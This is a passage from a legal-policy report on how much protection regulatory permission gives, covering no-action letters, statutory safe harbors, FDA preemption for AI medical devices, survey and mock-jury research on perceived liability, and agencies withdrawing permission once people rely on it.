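| Full FDA approval of a high-risk device | Can withdraw approval on legal grounds | States cannot add safety requirements of their own | Can sue mainly over breaches of federal requirements |
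| Approval or interpretation under a statutory safe harbor | Cannot impose liability under that statute | Must use other laws | Must use other laws |
| Waiver | Cannot enforce the waived rule while the waiver lasts | Can enforce their own rules | Can usually sue |
| FDA clearance as similar to an older device | Accepts that the company may sell the product | Can usually apply general safety law | Can usually sue |
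| No-action letter, comfort letter or enforcement discretion | Normally keeps its promise | Can act | Can sue |
| Official praise | Can act | Can act | Can sue |

Products with stronger evidence behind them do not always get more legal protection. The PREP Act of 2005 lets the US health secretary give companies that supply certain products in an emergency immunity from injury lawsuits, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Companies supplying Covid-19 vaccines had this immunity even before the FDA fully approved the vaccines. Congress wanted companies to act quickly, and it set up a compensation fund for people seriously injured by the products.

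### What a no-action letter leaves open

In its January 2025 policy, the CFPB wrote that a no-action letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" states or private plaintiffs. In its notice withdrawing that policy (Federal Register, 2025), the agency pointed out that state attorneys general may enforce some of the same federal law by suing under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the agency, and that three federal banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission share parts of its jurisdiction.

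The agency's own promise also depends on whether the seller described the sale accurately. Lockhart found that SEC enforcement staff did not treat a letter as a reason to stop investigating until they knew the sale matched the description. He thought a letter might discourage private lawsuits, but the Securities Act made people who unlawfully sold unregistered stock liable to the buyers, and the staff could not change that.

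The CFPB promised in its 2025 policy that if it ended a letter, it would not punish a company for actions the company took under the letter, with two exceptions. The first applied if the company had not tried in good faith to follow the terms and consumers suffered as a result. The second applied if the Bureau had broken the law in granting the letter, so even a careful company could be punished because of the officials' mistakes.

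Courts have agreed that the letters are not binding. In the Second Circuit's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995), pension funds challenged a letter that let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel leave a proposal about its employment policies off its shareholder ballot. The court held that the SEC could issue the letter without public notice and comment because the letter bound nobody. The funds could still sue Cracker Barrel directly.

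In practice, a no-action letter can still influence a judge. Many courts simply adopted the staff's views, but Nagy argued that they should examine the reasoning first. In *Gryl v. Shire Pharmaceuticals* (2002), the Second Circuit similarly held that a letter deserves weight only to the extent that its reasoning is persuasive.

In 2014, SEC staff told Walmart in a letter that they would not object if it left a shareholder proposal about its sale of certain guns out of its proxy materials. Trinity Church in New York, which had submitted the proposal, sued anyway and won in the trial court. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in 2015 after analyzing the SEC's rule for itself. Walmart won, but it had to defend its position in two courts despite the letter.

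### After the end of deference

For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, US courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty* (2025), by the law firm Bradley, explains that an agency's interpretation had given companies "some level of cover" in private lawsuits.

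No-action letters already gave little of this protection. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), one side argued that the courts had to defer to an opinion letter from a Labor Department official. The Supreme Court disagreed because such letters "lack the force of law", as DeLong recounts in an article for the Cato Institute. Judges can still give weight to a letter they find convincing, but a short letter without reasons gives them little basis for doing so.

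Formal rules lost more legal protection. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, describes a Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees that an appeals court found reasonable under *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, a different court held the same rule unlawful. A company that follows a rule now has more reason to worry that a court will later strike it down.

### Good-faith safe harbors

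Some statutes protect companies from that risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability*, a section of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender is not liable for anything it does in good faith while following an official CFPB rule or interpretation, or an approval from an official whom the Bureau has authorized to give one. The protection remains even if the Bureau later changes its position or a court finds that position invalid.

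Suppose a lender following an official interpretation rejects an applicant in March, a court strikes down the interpretation in September, and the lender rejects another applicant on the same basis in October. The March applicant cannot recover damages under the Act, even though the lender's practice was unlawful all along. The October applicant can, because by then the lender could no longer rely on the interpretation.

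The U.S. Code's *Good faith reliance on actions of Board of Governors* (2001) gives companies a defense if they relied on a rule, interpretation or "statement of approval" from the Federal Reserve. The Truth in Lending Act and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act contain similar provisions.

Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), a company like Payactiv could use the safe harbor in one of the three lending and payments laws only if officials concluded that its product complied with that law. The policy also says that an approval cannot bind states or private plaintiffs. This can be reconciled with the safe harbor if the approval itself binds only the Bureau and the safe harbor Congress enacted protects the company against everyone else.

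A no-action letter probably does not trigger a safe harbor. The CFPB expected each letter under its 2025 policy to state that it did not express "any legal conclusions", which makes it hard to describe the letter as an interpretation or approval. If the same agency gave one company a sandbox approval and another company a letter for a similar product, the first could therefore defeat a customer's claim under the statute, while the second would have to prove that it had obeyed the law.

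### A new rule on lending discrimination

A dispute over AI lending may soon test how far these safe harbors reach. Since 1977, the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognized an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how to apply this kind of test.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test and states that the Act does not authorize claims based on it. The rule took effect on July 21. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, for example by using a seemingly neutral factor as a stand-in for race.

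Borrowers can still argue in court that the Bureau has misread the Act. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Husch Blackwell, no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out effects claims, but none has issued a clear modern decision that they are available in every case.

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked courts to strike down the rule. Fair housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29.

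If the plaintiffs win, lenders will probably still invoke the safe harbor for loans they turned down while the rule was in force. The CFPB's official commentary now contains the same interpretation as the rule, and the agency says that good-faith compliance with the commentary protects a lender from civil liability. Borrowers could reply that the rule only rules out one kind of legal claim and doesn't describe a lending practice that a company could "conform" to. The lenders seem to have the better argument, since the safe harbor exists to protect people who relied on the agency's view of the law. But it would not cover decisions lenders made before the rule took effect.

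Borrowers can still sue under other laws. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that they can bring effects claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act. Every state except Mississippi also has its own law on credit discrimination, and some of these laws cover unintended effects. A CFPB interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act should have little influence on how state courts read them.

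### Relying on official advice

In criminal cases, people can sometimes defend themselves by showing that an official told them their conduct was legal, a defense US lawyers call "entrapment by estoppel". In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the state had punished people for doing what its own officials said they could do.

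Companies can use the defense too. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army's regulations had suggested for years that the law covered only waste that got in the way of ships. The Supreme Court held that the company should have had a chance to show that the regulations misled it.

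Courts generally require that the official was responsible for the law in question, knew the relevant facts and said that the conduct was legal. The defendant's reliance must also be reasonable. A no-action letter fits these requirements poorly, because staff say in it only that they do not plan to act. The letter could still help a company accused of a crime that requires a willful violation, since it suggests that the company was trying to obey the law. Conversely, Lockhart mentions a prosecution in which the defendant had ignored a staff letter refusing him no-action relief, which may have helped show that he acted willfully.

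The defense rarely works in civil cases, partly because their purpose is different. Whether the government misled the defendant matters when a criminal court is punishing wrongdoing, but a civil court is often deciding who should pay for an injury, and the injured person did not mislead anybody. Many civil claims also succeed without proof of bad intent.

Relying on official advice gives limited protection in civil cases, even against the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He received out-of-date information, earned too much and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against him because an official's mistaken advice does not entitle anyone to payments that Congress has not authorized.

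Companies do better when an agency tries to penalize them for following earlier official advice. In 1997, the US housing department said in a letter that a mortgage lender could send customers to insurers that then bought reinsurance from the lender's own subsidiary, if the price was fair. The CFPB later took over responsibility for the law, rejected that reading and ordered the lender PHH to pay $109 million, largely over past conduct. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was unfair to a company that had relied on the letter, and the full court reinstated that ruling in 2018. The letter helped PHH because its opponent was the government, and would have helped much less if a homeowner had sued.

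### When FDA permission blocks a lawsuit

For medical devices, the route to market largely determines whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, including the negligence and product liability law behind most injury claims. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing a safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. A court must therefore decide whether the FDA has set specific requirements for the device, and whether the patient's claim would add to them.

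In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device after reviewing whether it was substantially equivalent to an older one, rather than whether it was safe. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The Supreme Court found that the FDA had not required any particular design, so the patient's claims did not conflict with a federal requirement.

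In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, the Court ruled for the manufacturer. A Medtronic balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had full premarket approval, which meant that the FDA had weighed its benefits and risks and that Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Court held that a jury verdict for the patient would amount to a state requirement for a different catheter, so federal law blocked the claims.

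The majority argued that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but not the people it has helped, so the jury may demand a safer device that works less well. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, replying that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after a series of device injuries and was unlikely to have meant to take away their right to compensation. Her objection is strongest when a danger becomes known only after approval, because the FDA could not have weighed it.

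Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that they cannot sue a manufacturer just for deceiving the FDA. That case involved bone screws the agency had cleared, so the limit also applies to cleared devices.

### AI devices by route to market

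Suppose the FDA gives full approval to an AI tool that detects 95 percent of large tumors in its tests. A software fault then lowers the rate to 80 percent, and the tool misses a patient's tumor. The patient may be able to sue because the manufacturer did not supply the tool the FDA approved. But if the tool still detects 95 percent and the patient argues that a careful company's tool would detect 98 percent, federal law probably blocks the claim. The patient could make that argument if the FDA had only cleared the tool.

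Nearly all AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market through clearance, so their manufacturers usually remain open to state lawsuits. A smaller group, including Digital Diagnostics' retinopathy software in 2018, used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA sets "special controls" for each such type, such as required performance tests. A company can argue that these controls are specific federal requirements, as in *Riegel*. The law here is less settled, but the argument is more plausible if the patient's claim contradicts one of the controls than if the controls do not address the issue.

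Software updates make preemption harder to apply to AI. The FDA can authorize a plan for future changes, so a company does not have to apply again each time it retrains a model. A patient injured by a change outside the plan could argue that the company was no longer selling the approved product.

Enforcement discretion gives a manufacturer very little basis for arguing that federal law preempts a state lawsuit. When the FDA decides not to enforce its review requirements for a wellness watch or a device in the TEMPO pilot, it has not approved a design that a state court could contradict.

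### Why following the rules is not a complete defense

When preemption does not apply, a company can still tell the jury that it followed the regulations. This is normally treated as evidence that the company was careful, but not as conclusive proof. Regulations are often minimum standards, and officials write them before they know about every danger. A company that learns of a new danger from its own customers may have to do more than the regulations require.

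Some states give this evidence extra weight. In Utah, for example, courts presume that a product is not defective if it met the government standards for its industry, though the injured person can try to prove otherwise. Michigan went further and shielded makers of FDA-approved drugs from almost all product liability lawsuits, until its legislature repealed the law in 2023.

A company may need a no-action letter because it is not following the ordinary rule, so the letter is weaker evidence of reasonable care than compliance would be. In many states, breaking a safety rule is itself evidence of negligence, and an agency's decision not to enforce the rule doesn't erase the breach. An injured customer might also use the risks described in the company's application to show that it knew about the danger.

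Under some newer AI programs, the company explicitly remains responsible. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' legal remedies, and companies in the EU's AI sandboxes remain liable for harm to others.

### An AI lender and an AI diagnostic tool

Suppose the CFPB has given an AI lender a no-action letter under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender's model denies personal loans to 10,000 Black applicants whom an equally accurate model would have approved. Suppose also that a hospital uses an AI tool to read chest scans. The FDA cleared the tool as similar to an older one, and the new tool misses a patient's lung tumor.

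| Who might act | Against the AI lender | Over the AI diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that gave permission | Not over conduct the letter covers, if the lender described it accurately | The FDA can act if the tool is unsafe or its maker breaks the rules |
| State attorney general | Yes, under state law and some federal consumer law | Yes, for example over misleading marketing |
| Injured person, against the company | Yes, but needs proof of intent, or a law that covers unintended effects | Yes, for a defective design, poor warnings or negligence |
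| Injured person, against someone else | A bank that made the lending decisions | The doctor or hospital, for malpractice |

The applicants' hardest problem is the 2026 rule rather than the letter. Unless they can prove that the lender meant to discriminate, they will have to persuade a court that the Bureau is wrong about the federal Act, or rely on state law. The Fair Housing Act will not usually help because these are personal loans.

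The U.S. Code caps punitive damages in a class action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If the lender is worth $30 million, the cap is $300,000, or $30 for each of the 10,000 applicants. The applicants can also recover lawyers' fees and their actual losses, but each would have to show what the refusal cost them.

The patient has a clearer right to sue, but must prove that the mistake changed the outcome. If the tumor was already untreatable, or the doctor would have ignored a warning from the tool, the manufacturer may owe nothing. The doctor will probably blame the tool, and the manufacturer will probably blame the doctor for relying on it.

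Stronger permission would change both cases. If a sandbox approval covered its model, the lender could defeat the claims under the federal Act, including those over unintended effects, but not those under state law. If the diagnostic tool had full approval, its manufacturer could defeat most claims about its design. The patient could still sue the doctor, but if the doctor had used the tool sensibly, it might be that no one had to pay.

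## How much protection do firms, clinicians and jurors think permission gives?

Firms highly value protection from liability, and many doctors expect to be blamed at least partly when AI makes a mistake. It is less clear whether either group overestimates the protection that permission gives. Researchers have mostly measured how much people want protection or whom they blame for an injury, and have rarely compared people's beliefs with the law.

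### What developers would pay for liability relief

The longest-running research is on contaminated land, where a buyer can inherit the cleanup bill. Alberini, Longo and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Liability, Regulation and Economic Incentives in Brownfield Remediation*, surveyed 293 people at a property fair in Cannes. Most were developers, and the consultants answered as if they were a typical client. Each person saw pairs of imaginary sites and chose one from each pair. The sites differed in pollution, transport links, subsidies and how fast officials would respond. Some had a government certificate that relieved the developer of liability for further cleanup.

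The researchers calculated from these choices that people would give up about €1.5 million in subsidy for the certificate on a project with revenue of €7 million. The plausible range was roughly €0.9 to €2.1 million.

Developers who had never worked on contaminated land valued the certificate at €3.4 million, compared with €0.9 million for those who had. However, the certificate influenced the two groups' choices almost equally. The valuations differ because the researchers used subsidies to put a price on everything else, and the beginners cared much less about subsidies. The gap therefore doesn't show that beginners overrate official assurances.

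A better test compares people by their knowledge of cleanup law. In the published estimates, adding a certificate raised the chance of choosing a polluted site over a clean one from 19 to 34 percent among people unfamiliar with the law, and from 24 to 33 percent among those who said they knew it. Alberini and colleagues considered the differences between these groups negligible in practice, and the smaller effect of the certificate on people who knew the law is only just statistically significant.

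Even a clear difference could mean either that people who don't know the law overestimate how much a certificate protects them or that they exaggerate the danger it protects them from. For example, a developer who expects €2 million in liability and thinks the certificate removes three quarters of it will pay €1.5 million for the certificate, and so will one who expects €1.5 million in liability and thinks the certificate removes all of it. In Cannes, the people unfamiliar with the law were also somewhat more put off by pollution itself, which makes exaggerated fear a plausible explanation.

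American developers put a high value on protection from private claims, which official letters seldom provide. Wernstedt, Meyer and Alberini (2006), in *Attracting private investment to contaminated properties*, surveyed private developers by mail. Resources for the Future's summary, *What do developers want*, reports results from more than 300 of them, who considered a hypothetical $25 million housing project. Developers valued full protection from other people's claims for environmental damage at nearly 20 percent of the project's profit, and protection from further cleanup costs after officials had approved the cleanup at nearly 15 percent.

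If those values can be added together, a developer who thought a letter gave both kinds of protection, when it gave only the second, would value it at more than twice its worth. The survey can't measure how often developers make this mistake, because the researchers told them exactly what each protection covered. A US environmental comfort letter gives neither kind, so a well-informed developer should pay less for it than for the certificates in these surveys.

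State cleanup letters can offer more protection. Under Illinois law (*415 ILCS 5/58.10*), a No Further Remediation letter also covers an owner's heirs and a bank that acquires the site through foreclosure, though the state can void it if the site is not managed properly. Linn (2013), in *The Effect of Voluntary Brownfields Programs on Nearby Property Values*, found that when a site entered the Illinois program and was certified, a property a quarter of a mile away gained about 1 percent in value.

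Linn's estimate is useful because it comes from property values rather than survey answers, but it is weak evidence about beliefs. The letter doesn't protect the neighbors from lawsuits. Buyers would pay more for a nearby house if the land were less dangerous or if someone built something attractive on it, even if they had never heard of the letter.

### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

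Companies often treat official statements as binding even when the statements have no legal force. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Yale law professor Parrillo interviewed 135 people from government, industry and nonprofit groups. His summary on the blog Notice & Comment says they came from eight areas of regulation. He found that complaints that guidance was binding in practice were often justified.

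One reason companies follow suggestions they could legally ignore is that they want to know what is allowed. *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (Rubin, 2022) quotes an interviewee who wanted officials to explain this and would then "devise a business model within that". Companies may also worry about annoying an agency that has to approve their next product.

Such a company may understand the law well. Similarly, a company can know that a no-action letter isn't binding and still rely on it, because agencies normally keep such promises. But the company would be wrong to expect the same restraint from customers or state attorneys general.

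Parrillo (2018) testified to Congress that he had focused on documents meant to bind neither the agency nor the public, a description that fits no-action letters. However, evidence that companies cautiously follow an agency's suggestions is only weak evidence that they take the risk of reading too much into its permission.

### Managers who read about AI regulation

Information about regulation can change companies' stated plans for AI. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. Some read about a proposed general law on AI, and others about a privacy law or about regulation by their industry's regulator, such as the FDA for health care. According to a summary by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, another group read a reminder that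 existing law, including the law on injuries, already applied to AI.

Reading about regulation made managers less likely to say they would adopt AI and more likely to consider safety, privacy and discrimination important. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training employees and buying AI software. An earlier version of the research, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, reports that regulation by a specific agency discouraged adoption less than general regulation did.

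If reading about rules makes managers more cautious, reading about a permission signal might make them less cautious. But nobody in this experiment read that a regulator had allowed anything, and people do not always react to good news as strongly as to bad news. The experiment also recorded managers' intentions, which they could change without consequence.

Some companies do not treat a lack of rules as protection. UK companies, particularly in finance, said they were delaying AI because they expected new legislation, according to *AI regulation in UK a 'Wild West,' say reluctant companies* (Hersey, 2025), a report on interviews and similar research for the UK government. Waiting had option value for these companies, as in the earlier investment example. They would have had less reason to wait if they had thought the government's restraint settled their legal position.

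### What mock jurors decided about radiologists and AI

Jurors' beliefs matter because jurors can decide whether a company or doctor has to pay. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how AI affects such decisions. More than 1,300 US adults considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether AI had also examined the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

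The table gives the results for the brain case, which 652 people read, according to Nonalgorithmic and Brown University.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with the error rate for its negative results | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | 73% |
| AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 49% |

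With roughly 130 people per version, the difference between 56 and 50 percent could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 73 percent probably isn't. People judged the same human mistake more harshly when a machine had avoided it. The effect disappeared when they learned that half of the AI's warnings were false, which suggests they had assumed the AI was more accurate than that.

How a radiologist works with AI also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed after AI had flagged the scan. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75 percent said they had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had also looked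 before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that a second look might not help in the same way if the AI misses the problem too.

These experiments are about the use of AI and the order of work. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare an FDA-cleared tool with an uncleared one, so their results cannot show how much protection jurors think clearance gives. They do suggest that if jurors assume a cleared tool is highly accurate, clearance could help the manufacturer and hurt a radiologist who disagreed with the tool. The radiologist's lawyer would then want the jury to hear the tool's error rate.

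Following AI advice seems to be legally safer for doctors than rejecting it, at least when the advice is conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

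In the newer US sample, when the AI recommended the standard dose, people rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. German physicians also thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to judge whether a doctor was careless.

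Everyone in this experiment read that the AI was the hospital's usual system. That may have made following it seem more reasonable, as a regulator's permission might, but the experiment didn't test this by comparing it with an unfamiliar system.

### A product that met the standard

In an older mock trial, 55 percent of jurors sided with the plaintiffs against a company whose metal baseball bat had passed the required tests. The Jury Expert's *A Large-Scale Online Mock Trial Experiment Sheds Light on the Practical Needs* reports that a trial consultancy showed 1,375 people video arguments about a teenage pitcher whose brain was injured by a ball hit from the bat.

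Those jurors mentioned the company's dishonesty seven times as often as the bat's danger. A memo appeared to show that the company had designed the bat to get around the rules and meant to keep its test data from the regulator. A company that withholds bad results when it applies for a no-action letter could anger jurors in the same way, and the letter might then make its position worse.

The mock trial doesn't show how much meeting the standard helped, because every participant heard about the same bat, which had passed its tests. If it had failed them, the share siding with the plaintiffs might have been 80 percent, or it might have been 56 percent. The consultancy also advises companies on trials, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize lessons that companies could use.

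### What clinicians expect

Many clinicians do not seem to think AI will relieve them of responsibility. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system caused harm, and another 41 percent favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. These answers mix predictions with preferences, since a radiologist may want the manufacturer to share responsibility without expecting it to.

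Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable. One thought that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor" because doctors are supposed to supervise the system.

These doctors answered questions about AI in general. They might feel safer using a tool that the FDA had cleared or a state had admitted to its sandbox. But injured patients can usually sue the doctor even then, so doctors who expect to remain responsible are closer to being right about the law than those who expect the permission to protect them.

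Under Utah's draft law of November 2026, courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI result had met the standard of care, unless the system had shown something that could reasonably have revealed the error, according to Nonalgorithmic. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, but a hospital manager who heard only that the law "protects users of AI" could easily think the hospital was covered. The draft would also make hospitals record who is responsible for each AI tool if there is a legal claim, and those records would show who hospitals believe is responsible.

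Insurers' prices would be even better evidence, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges liability. Suppose an insurer charges a clinic $10,000 a year to cover an AI tool and lowers the price to $7,000 after the state admits the tool to a sandbox. The insurer must expect fewer or smaller claims, but the reason might be the sandbox's safety conditions rather than any legal protection.

### Do people think they have more protection than the law gives them?

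None of these researchers tested whether people overestimate the legal protection of a no-action letter, and none of the jury experiments varied whether a regulator had approved the product. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that people overestimate how much legal protection permission gives. Some probably do, but the mistake is unlikely to be equally common everywhere.

A company that applies for a letter usually has lawyers, and the letter often says that it binds nobody else. The company's business partners, investors and smaller rivals are more likely to misjudge what the letter covers, since many of them will never read it. A bank might join a lending platform because the platform has a letter, without noticing that the letter doesn't cover the bank.

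Researchers could test how much protection managers think a no-action letter gives. They would ask managers to estimate the chance that the agency will take action over a product and the chance that an injured customer will win damages. Half of the managers would first read that the company has a no-action letter. If they understand the letter, they might put the chance of agency action at 5 percent instead of 30, but their estimate for damages should be about the same as the other managers'. A slightly lower estimate for damages would be defensible, because judges sometimes give weight to a letter's reasoning, but 5 percent instead of 20 would be hard to justify.

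Even a large mistake about liability might not change what a company does. In the earlier example, a company gained from launching before safeguards were ready only if it expected to pay for less than about a tenth of the harm. A manager who wrongly thought a letter halved the company's liability would be badly misinformed, but would still wait for the safeguards.

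## Can a regulator withdraw permission once people rely on it?

A US regulator can usually withdraw permission for future conduct if it explains why and considers how people have relied on the permission. Punishing them for what they did while the permission lasted is much harder. But a regulator may choose not to withdraw permission even when it legally can, because users would complain to politicians or officials would have to admit a mistake.

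### What an agency must do to change its position

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means unreasonable or unexplained. In three main cases, the Supreme Court worked out what this requires of an agency that changes its mind.

For decades, the Federal Communications Commission generally did not punish broadcasters for a single swear word. It changed this policy in 2004, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). Under that ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts facts it found earlier, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

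From 1978, the Labor Department accepted that car dealers did not have to pay overtime to service advisers, the employees who sell repairs, and dealers negotiated pay on that basis. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation, so the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016).

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) was about DACA, a program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. When the first Trump administration tried to end DACA, it argued that nobody could rely on the program because its founding memo said it conferred no rights. The Supreme Court ruled that officials still had to consider claims of reliance, though such a disclaimer might weaken them. No-action letters usually contain similar disclaimers.

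Suppose an agency wants to end a letter covering an AI lender because the model wrongly rejects many borrowers. It can still do so if it acknowledges the change, describes the evidence, and considers both what the lender and its banks have spent and milder options, such as giving the lender six months to replace the model.

Courts have become stricter about such reversals since *Regents*, according to Vester in the *Yale Law Journal*. They now protect people who benefit from a policy as well as the companies subject to it. *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* notes that it is still not entirely clear who may claim a reliance interest. For example, patients who depend on a permitted service might have a claim even if the company providing it does not sue.

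### Flavored e-cigarettes

Two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, tried to use these principles against the FDA. They applied for authorization after the agency had postponed its review of e-cigarettes, and it rejected their applications in 2021. The companies said they had followed the FDA's guidance and the agency had then changed its requirements. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed and accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo", according to National Law Review.

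The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains that, under the test, a court first asks whether the agency changed its position, and only then whether it acknowledged and justified the change.

The companies failed at the first step on three of the disputed points, including what scientific evidence they needed, because the justices found the FDA's decisions "sufficiently consistent" with its guidance, according to Howe in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. Justice Samuel Alito described long, rambling documents in which the agency was "feeling its way toward a final stance."

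The companies did better on a fourth point. The FDA had told them that their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers would be "critical", but then did not consider the plans. The agency no longer disputed that this was a change, but argued that the plans would have made no difference because it had read very similar ones from other companies and rejected those products too. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit.

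This decision makes vague permission easier to withdraw than clear permission, because a company that has received only hints will struggle to show that the agency ever had a position to change.

Alito also wrote that companies have no serious reliance interest in their own predictions of when an agency will enforce the law, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). The case differs from *Regents* because the people in DACA had each applied for and received protection for a stated period, while the e-cigarette companies had drawn their own conclusions from the FDA's general enforcement priorities. A company with a no-action letter falls between the two, because the letter makes a promise to that company but staff usually say they may withdraw it.

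### Taking back a no-action letter

A court case over PredictIt, a website where people bet small sums on political events, tested this question. In 2014, CFTC staff sent a no-action letter to the New Zealand university that had launched the site. The letter allowed PredictIt to operate without registering if it followed certain terms, including limits of $850 per trader and 5,000 traders per contract. In August 2022, the staff withdrew the letter, saying the university had broken the terms without specifying which ones. They told PredictIt to close all its contracts by February 2023.

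Traders, academics and the companies running the site sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them 2–1. Judge Duncan (2023), in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, wrote that the letter counted as a license because the university had requested it to get permission before spending significant money. This meant, under the ruling, that the staff should have explained the withdrawal and given the university a chance to comply. The court said they should also have considered less drastic options, such as letting existing contracts run until the events people had bet on. The staff sent a fuller explanation in March 2023, but the court refused to let them add reasons after the fact.

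The ruling was preliminary, and Judge James Ho conceded in a concurrence that other appeals courts had treated such letters as informal advice. The court relied partly on a CFTC regulation under which the recipient of a letter "may rely" on it. The CFPB planned to use similar wording in letters under its short-lived 2025 policy, but a court might treat a letter without that wording differently.

If other courts follow the Fifth Circuit, agencies will find it easier to give permission than to take it back. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2025) points out that courts often cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. A competitor who thought PredictIt's letter was a mistake would probably have had no case against the CFTC, while PredictIt's traders could sue to preserve the letter.

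The CFTC warned that such lawsuits would discourage agencies from issuing letters at all. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that agencies might instead review requests more carefully and include more reasons, so companies would wait longer. The delay would make letters less attractive, but closer review might prevent some bad ones. The agency can still withdraw a letter properly. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* suggests that a new decision by the full commission would presumably not count as an after-the-fact excuse. In 2025, the CFTC let PredictIt continue with looser limits.

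### Fair notice, Ripple and Coinbase

Fair notice is a defense against punishment for past conduct. Under constitutional due process, the government may not penalize people who could not reasonably have known that their conduct was illegal. When the Fox dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the broadcasters won this time. The justices did not strike down the stricter policy, but they threw out the findings against Fox and ABC, along with ABC's fine of about $1.24 million, because the programs had aired before the agency announced the policy.

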